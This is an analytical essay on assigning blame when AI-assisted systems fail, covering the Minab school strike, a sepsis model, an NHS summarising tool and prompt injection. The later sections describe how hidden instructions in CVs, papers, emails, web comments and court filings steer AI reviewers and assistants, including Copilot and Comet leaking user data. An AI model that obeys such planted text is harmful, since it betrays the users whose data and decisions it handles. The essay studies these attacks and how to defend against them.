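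In the weeks before the war, planners added hundreds of locations to the list of targets. The platform they used warned them when intelligence was old and needed rechecking. CNN reported in July that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the opening of the war. Under American doctrine, commanders can also check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. Bloomberg couldn't establish whether anyone had started this procedure for the school.

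When bombs began falling on Tehran that morning, teachers in Minab called parents and asked them to pick up their children. Some parents had already arrived when the missiles hit, and five of them died.

### What is known, and from whom

Anyone can check the satellite images, and Bryant gave his name. Almost everything else about what happened inside the US government comes from anonymous sources. The analyst's note is better supported because both Bloomberg and the Associated Press reported it, though they may have spoken to the same officials. Accounts of the note also differ slightly. The Associated Press' source said the analyst had identified the building as a school, whereas according to The Decoder's summary, the analyst flagged changes at the site.

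The claim that commanders bypassed warnings comes from three unnamed sources cited by CNN. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeated the claim but credited CNN, so it isn't independent confirmation. The figures for staff cuts come from people familiar with the investigation. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the strike followed naturally from those cuts, but that is an opinion, and the entry was already wrong under Presidents Obama and Biden.

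An official inquiry could settle much of this. A general from outside Centcom submitted a first version of a report in April, according to members of Congress. In July about two dozen senators wrote a letter demanding its release (Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, *Cortez Masto, Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Report on U.S. Bombing*, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings when Newsweek published O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) on 26 November. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and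 explain what had happened.

The delay may itself involve a failure to pass on a correction. Cohen's sources said that Centcom had restricted access to interviews with the people involved in the strike, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes. A US official gave Cohen a more innocent explanation, saying that the failures went back years, involved several layers of the military and needed more examination.

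### How accounts of AI's role changed

The US military prepared its strikes with the Maven Smart System, a planning platform made by Palantir. According to The Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system. Many people suspected at first that AI had picked the school.

In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake behind the deadly strike on a school in Iran looked like ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blamed the people who had built target lists over many years and had missed changes in satellite photographs. Albergotti thought AI would have been less likely to make the mistake, because even an internet search could have turned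 up the school.

By May, AI's role in the strike seemed an open question again. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called it unclear, but mentioned a preliminary Centcom assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list. Bloomberg's June investigation was mostly about old databases. Some of the targeting experts it quoted wanted more AI, for example to compare each target with Google Maps and send anything odd to a person.

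Maven combines data from more than 150 sources, and the September investigation reported that some Centcom staff had expected it to spot outdated or conflicting intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. In November, former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

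These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. In March officials were asking whether an AI system had produced the false classification. It almost certainly hadn't, because the classification was years older than Maven's use in this war. By September people were asking why nobody had caught the error. If staff thought Maven checked the records, and Palantir thought the staff did, then the use of AI contributed to the strike by giving people a reason not to check the records themselves. A checker who approves labels without reading them because three labelers have already seen them makes the same mistake.

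### Who knew what

The table lists what each person or office reportedly knew before the strike, and what they could have done.

| Person or office | What they reportedly knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | The site had changed | Recorded the change, as they did, and perhaps told the database's keepers directly |
| Staff who reviewed the building later | Unclear, though they had reason to look at the site | Corrected the entry |
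| Defense Intelligence Agency | The database was old and relied on manual entry | Updated the entry and connected the separate tools |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite images | Unclear whether anyone there had noticed the change | Supplied recent images and pointed out the new walls and entrances |
| Centcom intelligence staff | Older data needed checking | Asked for new images or searched public sources |
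| Senior commanders | The platform had warned that target intelligence was badly out of date | Ordered checks, or postponed the targets that nobody had checked |
| Centcom's civilian-harm team | Unclear whether it knew the site was a target | Very little with one person left |
| Defense Secretary Hegseth | Unclear what anyone had told him about the database | Kept the staff who were correcting the no-strike list |
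| Palantir | Unclear whether it knew what Centcom staff expected of Maven | Told users plainly that Maven didn't check whether records were current |

Several of these people could each have prevented the strike on their own, so each would score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The scores don't distinguish the analyst, who did something about the problem, from the commanders, who reportedly approved the strikes despite the warnings.

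### Santoro's argument

Santoro, writing in June, uses Minab to argue that people confuse two kinds of failure. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The database wrongly listed the school as a military site.
2. A person using that database would have reached the same conclusion as an AI system.
3. So the fault lay in the information and not in the system that used it.
4. When the fault lies in the information, accountability falls on the people who maintain and verify it.

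He contrasts this with a system that detects fighters misusing one civilian vehicle and then treats every similar vehicle as a target. The original observation is correct but the system's inference from it is unreasonable, so the people who designed, tested and authorised the system should answer for the result.

Santoro is right that the distinction affects what needs fixing. If the Pentagon had switched Maven off in January, the school would still have been in the database as a military building. The United States made a very similar mistake without modern AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military planners assumed that the CIA had checked. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because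 his workforce was "spread thin". People who supply bad information are sometimes punished for it. In 2000, for example, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others over the bombing.

The second step may hold for a person who consults only the database, but a competent officer wouldn't do that with old information. The New York Times reports that intelligence officers are expected to use recent images to update older DIA data. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told The Washington Post that supplying current and accurate data had always been the biggest challenge with such systems, which supports Santoro. But he also told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

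The third step is also too quick, because a fault in the data doesn't rule out a fault in the system. At Minab, the analyst's tool had no connection to the database, and commanders could approve a target without dealing with a warning about it. Both are faults in system design, even if neither is a fault in an AI model. Santoro himself wants every investigation to examine both the data and the system before it reaches a finding. That is a good rule, and if he had followed it here, he would probably have reached a less simple conclusion.

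### The analyst who noticed

If accountability falls on the people who maintain information, the analyst from 2019 is an obvious person to question, because they knew the site had changed and the correction never reached the database. But they had looked carefully at the images and recorded what they found, and no one else in the chain seems to have done as much.

Whether the analyst should have done more depends on what they knew about the tool. An analyst who reasonably believed that notes in it reached the target database is like the nurse in Pennsylvania who corrected a baby's weight and had reason to think the order would change too. If everyone in the office knew that the two systems weren't connected, the analyst should probably have emailed whoever kept the database, since the email would have taken five minutes and a mistake about a building on a target list can kill people.

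Even then, the analyst's fault would be small, because there was no war with Iran in 2019 and the analyst could assume that several people would examine the building before anyone attacked it. The managers who left at least two intelligence databases unconnected to the main one deserve much more blame, especially after the auditors' criticism in 2020. They had longer to act, and only they could fix the problem for every building at once.

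There is also a practical reason not to be hard on the analyst. The note shows that somebody noticed the problem, and if an agency punished the analyst for not raising it more forcefully, the next analyst would learn to write nothing down. The agency would do better to give analysts a way to send corrections that somebody has to answer.

The staff who reviewed the building later are harder to judge. If they had both the database entry and recent pictures, they missed painted walls, new entrances and a playground, and it was their job to correct the entry. If they looked only at the base next door, or used images as old as the ones in the file, they may have had little reason to doubt the entry.

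### The commanders who were warned

Santoro's argument applies even less well to the commanders, whom CNN reported on a month after his article appeared. They used the database but didn't maintain it, and if CNN's sources are right, they knew it was badly out of date. Santoro could reply that he includes verification in the duty to maintain information, so his rule covers the commanders too. But then nearly everyone who approves a target also maintains data, and the rule no longer helps much in deciding whom to question first.

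The warnings seem to have concerned the age of the intelligence, and nobody has reported that they mentioned a school. The commanders could therefore say, probably truthfully, that they did not know children were in the building, but this is a weak excuse for someone who has just learned that the records may be wrong. A labeler who doesn't know what "2WW" means may not realise that she is missing anything, but the commanders had been warned. If they understood that some of the targets might no longer be military and still approved them all, their fault looks more like recklessness than carelessness.

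Commanders might have had a better excuse for ignoring the warnings if almost every record carried one, because people soon start clicking away an alert they see that often. Bloomberg reported that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so warnings may have been common. If 900 out of 1,000 targets carried the same warning, it would not have helped commanders find the dangerous ones, and the people who designed the alerts would share the blame. None of the reporting gives the number of warnings, so it is hard to say how much this matters.

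Time pressure is a real excuse in war, but a weaker one here than for a moving target. Albergotti's sources said that the compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that planners select in advance, and a building doesn't move. American forces and their allies struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to check a target against recent images and public sources. Checking 1,000 targets would take 4,000 hours, or a week's work for 100 analysts. The Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites to attack, so a check of this size doesn't seem out of reach. It may well have been too much for the analysts already at Centcom. The Washington Post's source thought the volume of data could have overwhelmed them. But a commander, unlike an analyst, can ask for more analysts or attack fewer buildings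 on the first day.

An article in Lawfare blames the institution more than any single office, arguing that the US military has the tools to reduce civilian harm and lacks only the commitment to use them. ProPublica reported in March that the Pentagon was close to implementing a plan to avoid civilian deaths when Trump officials sidelined it in 2025. This fits Thompson's view that people who could repair a defective structure can be to blame for what it does. On that view, the staff cuts matter too, because Bryant's office, though it didn't create the old entries, was one of the few with the job of correcting them.

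Faster planning makes all these omissions more harmful. Lawfare and Santoro point out that an AI system can quickly turn the same bad data into many bad decisions. According to O'Connor, American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month. If one in a thousand of those targets had an entry as wrong as the school's, 13 would have been struck by mistake.

### The sepsis model

Santoro's other example of bad information comes from a hospital. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a model meant to warn staff when a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At Michigan Medicine the model missed about two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Santoro blames the records, which he says were incomplete and inconsistently coded, with laboratory results and vital signs entered late or in fields the model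 couldn't read. If so, the nurses and clerks who kept the records are the people to question.

The figures are right, but the study they come from doesn't support the explanation. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them (12%) involved sepsis.

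Wong and colleagues also calculated how often the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. It did so 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. Wong and colleagues were measuring how well the model predicted sepsis. They didn't audit how promptly staff filled in the records or trace the missed cases to late or careless entries.

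*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Fahad Kamran and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same university, suggests another explanation. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when scores from the whole hospital stay were counted. That fell to 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. The model seemed to be picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so it would give them little useful warning.

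Before a doctor suspects an infection, the record may have no blood culture in it because nobody has ordered one, so no nurse is at fault for failing to enter it. A model that needs such results to recognise sepsis has a design problem, and by Santoro's own rule the people who designed, tested and bought it should answer for that.

Poor record-keeping may still have made things worse at Michigan, since busy wards enter some results late. But Epic was selling the model for use in those wards. If it works only with more accurate and timely records than hospitals keep, its designers should have found that out before nurses had to use it. A hospital that accepted Santoro's explanation might spend a year training staff to enter results sooner and still miss most of its sepsis cases.

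### A diagnosis the patient never had

Sometimes an AI system makes an error because it relies on a false record that another system produced. In July 2025, Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune that a healthy London man in his twenties had received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he didn't have diabetes. At a blood test the next day, a nurse asked him about the diagnosis, and they looked at his notes together.

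The diagnosis came from a summary by Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health that his doctor's practice used to process documents. The man had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary didn't mention it. It described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, and listed medicines and doses he had never taken. It gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital", on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

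A National Health Service representative told Fortune that this was a one-off case of human error. A staff member whose job was to check summaries had spotted the mistakes and started correcting them, but got distracted and saved the original version instead. The screening invitation presumably resulted from the false entry.

The staff member could have prevented the invitation, and saving the right version was part of her job. She was probably a little careless. But "human error" describes only the last step. She had found every mistake that mattered, and her slip did harm only because the software had invented a diabetic patient. Another NHS employee told Fortune that such slips are fairly inevitable if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. If each checker saves the wrong version once in 500 times, a practice that processes 100 documents a day will save a wrong version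 about once a week. Whether this harms anyone depends mostly on how often the AI drafts are wrong.

Like the analyst in 2019, the staff member noticed an error but failed to get the correction into the record that other people used. Her job was easier because the right record was open in front of her, but the practice and the software company could have made it even easier. For example, the software could have kept the AI's version out of the patient's record until somebody approved it, so that a distracted person would leave the record unchanged instead of wrong.

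This case fits both of Santoro's categories. For the screening service, it was a failure of information, because the service received a false diagnosis and acted on it sensibly. For the practice, it was a failure of a system, because an AI tool had recorded tonsillitis as diabetes. An investigator who started from the eye clinic and stopped at the first bad record would blame the practice's staff and never investigate Anima Health.

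After correcting the man's record, the practice would also need to tell the screening service, which may keep its own list of people to invite every year, and anyone else who had received a copy of the summary. Otherwise he could get another letter in twelve months.

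## Authors who plant instructions for AI systems

Most of the people described so far made a mistake or failed to correct one. Others write text to mislead an AI system. For example, a job applicant might add a line to her CV, hidden from human readers, in which she instructs any AI system that reads it to recommend her for an interview. This is *prompt injection*, which means placing text in material that an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. Unlike data poisoning, it works on a finished model and requires no access to the training data.

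### Why a model may follow a stranger's instructions

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, used the CV example to explain the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The employer's software gives a language model a single text containing the employer's instruction to score the CV, followed by the CV. A human assistant would know that the instruction came from her boss and the CV from a stranger. A language model repeatedly predicts the next word, or part of a word, from all the text so far. Nothing in that process inherently separates instructions from information, so the model may follow a sentence in the CV that reads like an instruction.

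Developers now train models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, then the user's, then anything on a web page. This helps only when the model identifies the source correctly. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes attacks in which a model mistakes text from a website for a message from its user. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, September 2026) says there is still no complete fix.

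David C contrasts this with an older attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent that attack completely by making sure the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. He doubts that anyone will be able to do the same for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable". A stranger can get such a system to use powers that its owner gave it for something else. If he is right, we can't simply blame developers for failing to remove the weakness, though we can still ask who should have limited the damage.

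A job applicant is an unusual preparer of inputs because she has no contract with the employer and no supervisor. A labeler has a contract and a guide, and a clerk has an employer who can train her, check her work and dismiss her. The applicant may not know which system will read her CV. She still has the ordinary duty not to deceive people, but others can hold her responsible for breaking it only if they know who she is. Conferences and courts usually know who wrote a document, but a website may not know who left a comment.

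### Hidden requests in scientific papers

Some of the clearest cases come from academic publishing. Before accepting a paper, a journal or conference asks other researchers, called reviewers, to read it and recommend a decision. Some reviewers give the paper to a chatbot. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that authors had posted papers online with instructions for such chatbots hidden in them.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, including which strengths to praise and which small, easily fixed weaknesses to mention.

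Searching for known phrases misses requests worded differently, so 18 is a minimum. Lin found no hidden requests in published papers at the time, but Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that the publisher of a biomechanics journal has since retracted a paper containing one. Its authors admitted adding the request to a revised version, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

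When Nikkei Asia asked about the manuscripts, one author said they planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the hidden request as a way to counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI. On this view, the request tests whether reviewers use AI, and if the rules forbid that, it affects only reviewers who break them.

Lin replies that a real test would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by telling the model to review a completely different paper. Lin also points out that the excuse is convenient, because the author gets a good review if nobody notices the request and can call it a test if somebody does.

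The requests would have been poor tests for chatbot use in any case, because people write glowing reviews too. An author who wanted to catch reviewers using chatbots could have told the editor beforehand, which would also have been good evidence that the author was sincere.

Lin infers the authors' intentions from their wording, which is stronger evidence about the group than about each person in it. Whoever hid the sentences from human readers did so deliberately, but seven manuscripts used exactly the same words, so some authors may have copied the trick without much thought, and some of their co-authors may have known nothing about it.

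It is less clear how well the requests worked. Lin cites an experiment in which planted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in his own trial the hidden requests made no difference when the user had explicitly asked for criticism. Lin thinks the attempt is misconduct whether or not it succeeds. This seems right, since the author doesn't control how a reviewer words a question to a chatbot. Success still matters to other researchers, who may lose a place at the conference to a weaker paper.

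The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, added a statement to ICML's *Publication Ethics* in July 2025. They called it scientific misconduct to hide a request for a favourable review in a paper, even though they had forbidden reviewers to use AI to produce reviews. They compared it to bribery, where an author who offers a reviewer money is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it.

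The comparison with bribery is a good answer to an author who says only a cheating reviewer would have been fooled, but it fits the reviewer less well. A reviewer who takes a bribe knows what the money is for, while one who uploads a paper to a chatbot doesn't know the author has planted instructions in the paper. He is to blame for not judging the paper himself, but he never agreed to favour it.

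ICML found a few hidden requests among the papers it had already accepted. It kept those papers in the programme because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, but it reported the authors to its oversight committee and board.

The rules for 2026 are stricter. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject all of an author's submissions for prompt injection, "regardless whether all authors knew about it". ICML requires every co-author to approve the final version, but a co-author could read it carefully and still miss an invisible sentence. The rule therefore works like strict liability, because it can penalise people who did nothing wrong, such as a student whose supervisor added the hidden instruction without telling her. However, organisers usually can't find out which author added it, and the rule gives every author a reason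 to check the file.

Authors can also influence AI reviewers without hiding anything. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording a paper's abstract improved AI reviewers' verdicts, although the science stayed the same. The most effective rewording succeeded about 38% of the time. It took about five minutes, cost about a dollar, and was hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

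An author who rewords an abstract purely to get a better verdict from a chatbot may have the same aim as one who hides a request in the paper, but deceives human readers less, if at all, because they can see every word and judge the paper for themselves. A conference can enforce a ban on hidden text by searching files for it, but has no practical way to enforce one on this kind of rewording, so people who rely on AI verdicts have to be careful about how much weight they give them.

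### Conferences that test their reviewers

In 2026 ICML hid instructions of its own. It let some reviewers use AI to help them understand papers and polish their writing, but banned it entirely for others. Everyone under the total ban had either chosen it or said they would accept either rule.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked for banned use of AI in reviews. They placed a hidden instruction in each submission for any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review. They had picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review written under the ban at 1 in 10,000. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning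 it.

The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Of these reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who had to review other people's papers in return for submitting their own. ICML rejected 497 papers connected with those 398 people, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

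Agarwal and colleagues say that they were enforcing a promise, not judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the reviews. This makes the check easier to defend, because the organisers had good evidence that a reviewer had used AI but not of why. A tired reviewer who wanted help with one paragraph could receive the same penalty as one who hadn't opened the paper.

For co-authors, the penalty meant losing a paper because of a colleague's review of someone else's. They had little chance of preventing it, because reviews are confidential. The best argument for the penalty is that a group that submits papers is obliged to review others, and one that names a reviewer and then supplies a chatbot's work hasn't met that obligation. That is reasonable for the senior researchers who decided who would review, but harsher on a student who had no say and needed the paper to finish her degree. ICML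 could instead have banned the reviewers from submitting to the next conference, which would have put more of the burden on the people who broke the rule.

The reviewers also may not have done much harm. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the same conference. Among papers whose authors would accept either rule, the organisers randomly moved 10% to the total ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the rest. The experiment compared two rules rather than honest and dishonest reviewers, and many people ignored the rules. But it gives little support to the idea that AI use was distorting decisions on a large scale, so the main argument for the penalties is that the reviewers broke their promise.

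Most reviewers who broke the ban probably went undetected. The check flagged only about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews, but in an anonymous survey after the reviewing had finished, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using AI. The first figure counts reviews and the second counts people, and the survey excluded those who had been caught. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the method may catch only the most careless users, such as those who paste a chatbot's answer straight into the form. If so, the 506 reviewers it caught were not necessarily the worst offenders, and some others avoided detection by editing the text more.

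The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) adopted a similar check for its 2026 meeting. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer was reviewing eight papers when he converted a file to another format and saw the hidden text. He assumed the authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He changed his mind after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it online.

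Auer's mistake is understandable. He knew that authors sometimes hide instructions, and NeurIPS hadn't told him that it was hiding them too. The authors had no way to defend themselves, because they didn't know that anyone had changed their file. When reviewers asked, the organisers told them not to penalise the papers, but that didn't help authors whose reviewers never asked. Anyone investigating planted text therefore needs to know who handled the document after its author.

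Auer thinks that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the trust on which reviewing depends. Sara Atito, an AI researcher who found the text in all four papers she was reviewing, calls the trap a "poor mechanism" that won't solve the larger problems. She thinks we blame reviewers too much because they are "the visible point of failure". Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and many authors have to review whether or not they have time. As with the labelers who rushed, whoever set the workload may share the fault.

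Nihar Shah, who led the check at ICML, told The Transmitter that it had "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of colleagues who paste in AI reviews without any effort. His side has some merit. For 29.4% of ICML's main papers, the authors had specifically asked for reviews without AI, and a promise of such reviews doesn't protect them much if nobody checks that it is kept. Honest reviewers also lost nothing under ICML's check, unlike the honest authors in Auer's pile.

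The risk to authors seems avoidable. Organisers could announce that every paper contains a hidden check, without revealing the wording, and tell reviewers to report any hidden text instead of acting on it. NeurIPS says it can't discuss its instructions in detail "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention". But ICML's method was public for almost the whole review period and still caught hundreds of people.

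### When a wrongdoer takes advantage of an AI system

If a company's assistant follows instructions that a criminal planted and gives away customers' data, the company can blame the criminal. This excuse has some force, because only the criminal chose to do harm, and we often stop looking for someone to blame once we have found a person who acted deliberately. If an arsonist burns down a warehouse, few people blame the shop that sold him the matches.

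But most people would blame a house-sitter who went out and left the front door open if a burglar then walked in. The burglar is more to blame, but the house-sitter was still careless. (How courts treat harm that a third party does on purpose is a separate matter.) Unlike the shop, the house-sitter had taken on the job of keeping burglars out. A company that gives an AI assistant access to other people's data has taken on a similar job.

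ICML treats reviewers in much the same way. Its policy, which Kim and colleagues reproduce, makes reviewers "fully responsible" for everything in their reviews, whatever AI tools they use. A reviewer who pastes in a chatbot's praise can't pass the blame to the author who planted the request for it. She has a much better excuse if she had permission to use AI, read the whole paper herself and was slightly misled by a distorted summary, because she took the precautions that the conference asked for.

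By 2026, it was hard to believe that a company had never heard of prompt injection, though this was perhaps plausible in 2022, when the term was new. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke into AI agents in different ways within ten days in July, all through the same underlying flaw. The same month, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

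Control is harder to judge, since no deployer can make a language model immune to planted instructions. Filters help, but suppose an assistant reads 50,000 emails from outsiders every month, 50 of them contain planted instructions, and a filter stops 99% of those. About six a year will still get through. These would lead only to strange drafts if the assistant can just draft replies for someone to check, but each could cause a serious leak if the assistant can send confidential files to anyone. The company can limit the harm because it chooses what the assistant is able to do.

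David C therefore recommends limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, an assistant reading an outsider's text should have no more power than the company would give that outsider. He adds that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be wrong to use a language model for the job. A deployer who ignores such advice and suffers a theft is like the house-sitter, but one who follows it and still loses something minor has probably done enough.

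In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Its researchers had shown that an outsider could send an employee an email with planted instructions, and that Copilot might later read it and pass company information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Aim blamed the design of such assistants, which process trusted and untrusted text together. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that customers didn't need to do anything and that none had been affected.

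Those customers were deployers, but it is hard to see what they did wrong. They couldn't see the flaw or repair it, and they had bought Copilot so that it would read their email. But they decided which files it could open, so a company that had given it access to everything would have shared the blame if a real attacker had exploited the flaw first.

In August, researchers at Brave, which makes a web browser, reported a similar flaw in Comet, a rival browser from Perplexity. They asked Comet's built-in assistant to summarise a Reddit page on which a comment contained planted instructions. The assistant followed the instructions and gave away the user's email address and a login code. Brave had a commercial reason to criticise a competitor, but its researchers had demonstrated the flaw. They put the responsibility on the browser, which they said should treat everything on a web page as untrusted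 and ask the user before doing anything sensitive. Perplexity said it had worked with Brave to fix the flaw, though Brave later found the fix was incomplete.

In both cases researchers had written the planted text themselves, so there was no criminal to blame, which probably made it easier for everyone to focus on the product. If a thief had emptied a user's bank account, Perplexity might have said more about the thief, although the browser would have been equally vulnerable.

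A vendor that knows about a flaw has less excuse for leaving it unfixed. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was still leaking personal data in August in response to web text planted by a researcher, although its maker had known about the flaw since June. A difficult repair might reasonably take two months, but the vendor can usually switch off the vulnerable feature or warn its users in the meantime.

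The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, spreads the responsibility more widely. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* assigns parts of it to developers, deployers, companies that supply tools, websites that agents visit, and users. Developers should train models to resist planted text, for instance, while deployers should restrict what an agent can reach and record what it does. The Forum also warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent, since an attacker generally needs all three to steal data.

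This is sensible security advice, but "shared responsibility" can easily bring back the problem of many hands. After a theft, the developer could blame the deployer for granting too many permissions, the deployer could blame the user for approving them, and the user could say she didn't understand what she was approving. The Forum partly answers this by saying that guidance should match what each party directly controls. A dentist who buys a ready-made assistant to book appointments can't retrain the model, and may not even be able to change its permissions. If the assistant's default settings let any patient's email trigger a refund, most of the blame belongs to the company that chose those settings. A bank that built its own assistant on the same model, with a security team to advise it, would have no such excuse.

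### Four people who pass on planted text

Suppose a foundation that gives grants to small theatres uses an AI assistant to read applications, look at the applicants' websites and rank the applicants. Planted text could reach the assistant through any of four people.

| Person | Knew about the planted text? | What they could have done | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant who hides an order to rank her theatre highest | Yes | Left it out | High |
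| Applicant who hides a harmless order to find out whether a machine is judging her | Yes | Asked the foundation, or told someone about the test beforehand | Little or none if the test is fair |
| Clerk who forwards the first applicant's file | No | Followed any rules on checking files from outside | Usually none |
| Theatre owner whose website carries a stranger's planted comment | No, until somebody tells her | Removed the comment once she knew | None at first, more if she ignores a warning |

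The applicant who plants instructions to get a higher ranking is to blame even if the assistant ignores them. Courts have taken this view of people who hide instructions in legal documents. According to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026), an American judge called one man's attempt "serious litigation abuse" and withdrew his right to file electronically. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that the man, who was representing himself, hid more instructions after he was caught. Someone who does this once might claim not to have known it was wrong, but that is much harder to believe the second time.

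In Brazil, a court's own AI system flagged hidden text that asked for only superficial scrutiny of a filing, and the lawyers responsible were fined $16,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*). The court was not at fault because it had guarded against the trick, but catching the attempt didn't make the lawyers any less guilty. The foundation should hope to be as well prepared and as free of blame as the court was.

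The applicant running a test might tell the assistant to put the word "pineapple" in its assessment. Lin mentions teachers who do something similar to catch students who get a chatbot to write their essays. The applicant gains nothing if the test works, and the foundation loses very little. But she is still secretly interfering with somebody else's system, so she should make sure the instruction can't affect other applicants, and own up soon afterwards.

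She also lacks the authority that ICML had over its own reviewing. ICML said in 2025 that hidden prompts meant to detect AI use were acceptable, but its 2026 rules forbid authors to insert text intended to manipulate a model, which seems to rule out even a harmless test. This rule is reasonable if authors can ask the organisers to check for AI use. An applicant has a stronger case for finding out herself if a foundation refuses to say whether it is using AI to judge her application.

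The clerk contributes to the result, because without her the file wouldn't have reached the assistant. But she can't see the planted text, and opening and forwarding applications is her job. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) describes emails designed to fool both the people who open them and their AI assistants. If an email looked suspicious even to a human reader, and the foundation had trained its staff to report such emails, the clerk would be somewhat at fault for forwarding it. Otherwise she isn't at fault, and the foundation should make sure that planted text she forwards unknowingly does no harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes one design that tracks where each piece of text came from, so that a stranger's file would still be identified as a stranger's after a colleague had forwarded it.

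The theatre owner contributes even less. She lets visitors post comments about last night's play, and one of them posts a comment telling AI systems to rank a rival theatre first. She has no reason to expect a foundation's software to follow instructions on her comments page, and it would be unreasonable to expect her to test every comment on several models. Her duty begins when she learns of the comment. Deleting it takes a minute, so she would have little excuse for leaving it up until the grants were announced. A large site such as Reddit, with paid staff and software for finding abuse, can reasonably be expected to look for planted text without waiting for a complaint.

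The foundation might doubt the owner's innocence, because Zscaler's examples show that some website owners plant the text themselves. It would need to find out who wrote the comment before disqualifying her theatre, or it could make the same mistake Auer made with the first paper in his pile. In this case the stranger was trying to help a rival, so the theatre whose page carried the planted text stood to lose the grant.

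## How people assign blame in practice

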